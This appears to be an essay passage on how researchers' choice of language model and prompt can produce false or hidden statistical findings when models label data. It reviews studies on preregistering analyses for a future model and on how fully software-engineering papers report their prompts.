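A few different labels can change a conclusion. Suppose people label 500 sentences from each of two parties and find 200 right-wing sentences in one group and 220 in the other. The difference is 1.3 standard errors, which isn't significant. If a model instead labels 195 and 230 sentences as right-wing, the difference is 2.2 standard errors, which is significant, although the model may have labelled only 15 of the 1,000 sentences differently.

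The table shows the percentage of conclusions that were wrong. The overall rate is the average of two error rates, one for cases where human labels gave a significant difference and one for cases where they did not.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
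| Qwen3 8B | 31.4 | 34.9 | 7.6 | 36.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 50.3 |
| Random labels | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | 52.6 |

These rates describe a researcher who picks a reasonable prompt and has no preferred result. Baumann and colleagues checked whether a researcher looking for a particular result could get it from some combination of model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination produced a false positive. Where human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%.

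The paper says a handful of reworded prompts can make almost anything look significant, but these figures come from 90 to 126 combinations per task. Using only the seven best models still left at least 35 combinations, and for 69.7% of the hypotheses, at least one of them produced a false positive.

The paper also reports that prompt design accounts for less than 1% of the variation its statistical model explains. Wording could still matter, because the statistical model explains only 15% of the variation in errors and includes just two features of the prompt: whether it contained solved examples and whether its instructions were detailed. Differences between paraphrases could be part of the other 85%.

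The error rates also have limits. A result that falls just short of significance with human labels and just past it with a model's labels counts as a false positive, even though the two analyses nearly agree. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, but they also occurred far from it. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and current ones may label more accurately.

Human labels were the best protection. A test based on only 100 human labels and no machine labels had a false positive rate of around 10%. With 1,000 human labels, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower than with any method that used a model. Statistical corrections that combine both kinds of label also reduced false positives, but they raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend collecting as many expert labels as possible,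 reporting every combination of model and prompt tested, and fixing these choices in advance.

### Preregistering on a model that doesn't exist yet

Researchers preregister a study by publishing their plan before they collect the data, so that they can't adjust it to the results. Preregistration offers little protection when the data come from a language model that anyone can already use, because a researcher can try 50 prompts in private and then preregister the one that worked.

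Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way round this:

1. Develop the prompt and analysis on current models.
2. Preregister both, along with precise rules for which future models will count.
3. Wait for the first eligible model to come out.
4. Run the analysis on that model and report the result.

They tested the idea on two tasks where any effect had to be false. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and the researchers assumed none were. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day should have fewer about half the time. The researchers ran 11 setups, with different prompts and settings, on 20 models. They counted a setup as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews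 as AI or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

Seventeen of the 23 hacks on the review task (73.9%) and 32 of the 44 on the diary task (72.7%) failed on the next model released. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment, in which six of the seven setups that had hacked the previous model failed on the first eligible new one.

The diary result is weaker evidence than it looks. In the paper's full results, 44 of 184 valid diary results (24%) counted as hacks. Many of these may have been noise, since 100 coin tosses give at least 53 heads about 31% of the time. Only two of the 44 reached 59%, the level at which the paper's one-sided test becomes significant. A setup that had just hacked one model hacked the next in 27% of cases, so success on one model barely predicted success on the next. Success carried over somewhat more on the review task, where 26% of hacks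 succeeded again, compared with a hack rate of 12% among all valid results.

The protocol therefore seems to work mainly by taking away the researcher's chance to search for a prompt that works. This is still useful, and the median wait would have been about ten days in the period studied. Real effects were also about as likely to reappear on the next model as in a repeat test on the same one. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that someone could secretly preregister many prompts and report only the one that worked. Registries can make this harder by blocking near-duplicates or eventually publishing every plan.

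The protocol would need to change for tuned benchmark scores. A prompt developed on older models may suit a new one badly, so testing only that prompt would measure how well it transfers between models. An evaluator could instead preregister the tuning procedure, including the candidate pool or optimiser, the budget, the selection set and the extraction rule, and apply it to each new model.

### What researchers report in practice

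Preregistration is of little use if papers don't include their prompts. Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, checked 286 papers from three leading software engineering conferences. They also asked reviewers for those conferences what a paper should contain and turned the answers into a guideline. The table compares some of the guideline's items with what the papers did.

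| Item in the guideline | Papers that did it | Reviewers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Name the model | 92.3% | Essential (97.8%) |
| Give its exact version | 16.4% | Essential (82.0%) |
| Give the exact prompts | 57.7% | Essential (68.5%) |
| Discuss how the prompts might affect the validity of the results | 21.7% | Essential (60.7%) |
| Explain how the authors refined the prompts | 45.5% | Desirable (51.7%) |
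| Give results for several prompts | 43.4% | Desirable (43.8%) |

Only 89 of the 612 people invited gave usable answers, so the reviewers may care about prompts more than most. The papers date from 2022 to 2025, and reporting improved slightly over those years. Even so, the missing versions and prompts make many of these studies impossible to repeat exactly.

The guideline is a reasonable minimum for papers that use a language model as a tool, but it isn't enough for a tuned score. A paper could meet all seven essential items without saying that its authors tried 100 prompts and chose the one that scored best on the test set. Explaining how the prompts were refined is only "desirable", and no separate item covers the number of prompts tried, the questions used to choose between them or the budget for each model.

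These details are easy to leave out. Korn and colleagues, who used language models to find relevant papers, give the full instruction, the exact model versions and the main setting. They also say they tried various prompts and kept the one that found the largest number of relevant papers, and that their final method found 98.3% of the relevant papers in a sample they had screened by hand. But they don't say how many prompts they tried, or make clear whether they used the same sample to choose the prompt.
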